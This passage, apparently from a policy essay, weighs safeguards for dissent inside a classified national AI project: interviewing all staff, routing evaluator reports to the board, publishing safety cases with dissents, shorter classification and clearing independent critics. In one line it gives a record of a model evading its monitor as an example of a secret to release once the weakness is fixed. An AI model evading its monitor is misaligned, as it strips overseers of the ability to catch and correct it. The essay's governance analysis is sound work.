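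Evaluators could protect staff by interviewing everyone who works on a model, so that nobody stands out by talking. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing personnel as a way for states to verify an AI agreement, because interviews are simple and have precedents. How well they work depends on whether people with something to hide can lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse lie-detection technology. In a secret project, interviews would be safer without managers or polygraph examiners present.

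A secret project would also have to decide who receives the evaluators' full report. If it went only to the project's director, the director could ignore it as easily as an employee's objection. Sending it to the inspector general and the board as well would keep it secret but make it much harder to suppress.

### Publishing safety cases

Every safeguard discussed so far would leave the secrecy in place and is meant to make it tolerable. Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to publish safety cases would reduce the secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes requiring safety cases, but only for the board. Publication would restore some of the staff's ability to raise concerns with outside researchers and the press, because experts without clearances could look for errors and staff would have an official document to discuss.

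A published safety case could still mislead, because leaders would write it to justify going ahead and might withhold the strongest evidence against doing so as too sensitive to release. Publishing dissents alongside safety cases could help. At the NRC, dissenters can ask the agency to publish their objection and management's response, with or without their name, after managers decide what to redact. An AI project could do the same but let the board decide on the redactions.

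### Classifying less, and for less time

Kokotajlo and Forethought favour guarding the weights but not safety information, which in a national project would amount to narrow classification. A bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed limiting classification more generally in 1997. It recommended that Congress set the rules for classification by law, and that secrets expire after ten years unless an agency showed that they still needed protection. Narrower classification would partly restore every outside route for dissent, since staff could discuss whatever the government had not classified.

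Current rules already require officials to set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot decide on one, the usual limit is ten years, which they can extend to 25. These periods are far too long to help anyone dispute the release of an AI model. The State Department took more than 30 years to publish Boyatt's memo, and did so only after losing a lawsuit.

An AI project would need to tie the expiry of secrecy to events that happen sooner. For example, a record of a model evading its monitor could become public once engineers had fixed the weakness or retired the model. Staff still could not warn the public before the decision, but leaders would know that whatever they had been told would soon be public. The obvious risk is that officials would keep extending the secrecy, because they can nearly always argue that an old weakness reveals something about a new model. The board or another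 independent body could decide on extensions and refuse them when disclosure would cause only embarrassment.

### Clearing independent critics and congressional staff

Some information will be too dangerous to publish under any rule. Forethought would share it with trusted outsiders, who would need clearances if the project were classified. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which would bring some of the industry's critics inside. This would replace consultation with outside researchers and provide Congress with aides who could understand a technical warning.

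The government would still decide who got a clearance and who kept it. It could clear only friendly experts and still claim that the project had been independently reviewed, or it could clear a critic and later suspend the clearance. Congress could reduce this risk by choosing some of the experts itself and letting them appeal clearance decisions to a body outside the executive branch.

Critics who accepted clearances would also take on the lifelong duty of secrecy and perhaps prepublication review. If nearly all the leading experts accepted, few people with the knowledge to challenge the project would remain free to speak. It would be wiser to clear a small number and leave the rest to examine the published safety cases.
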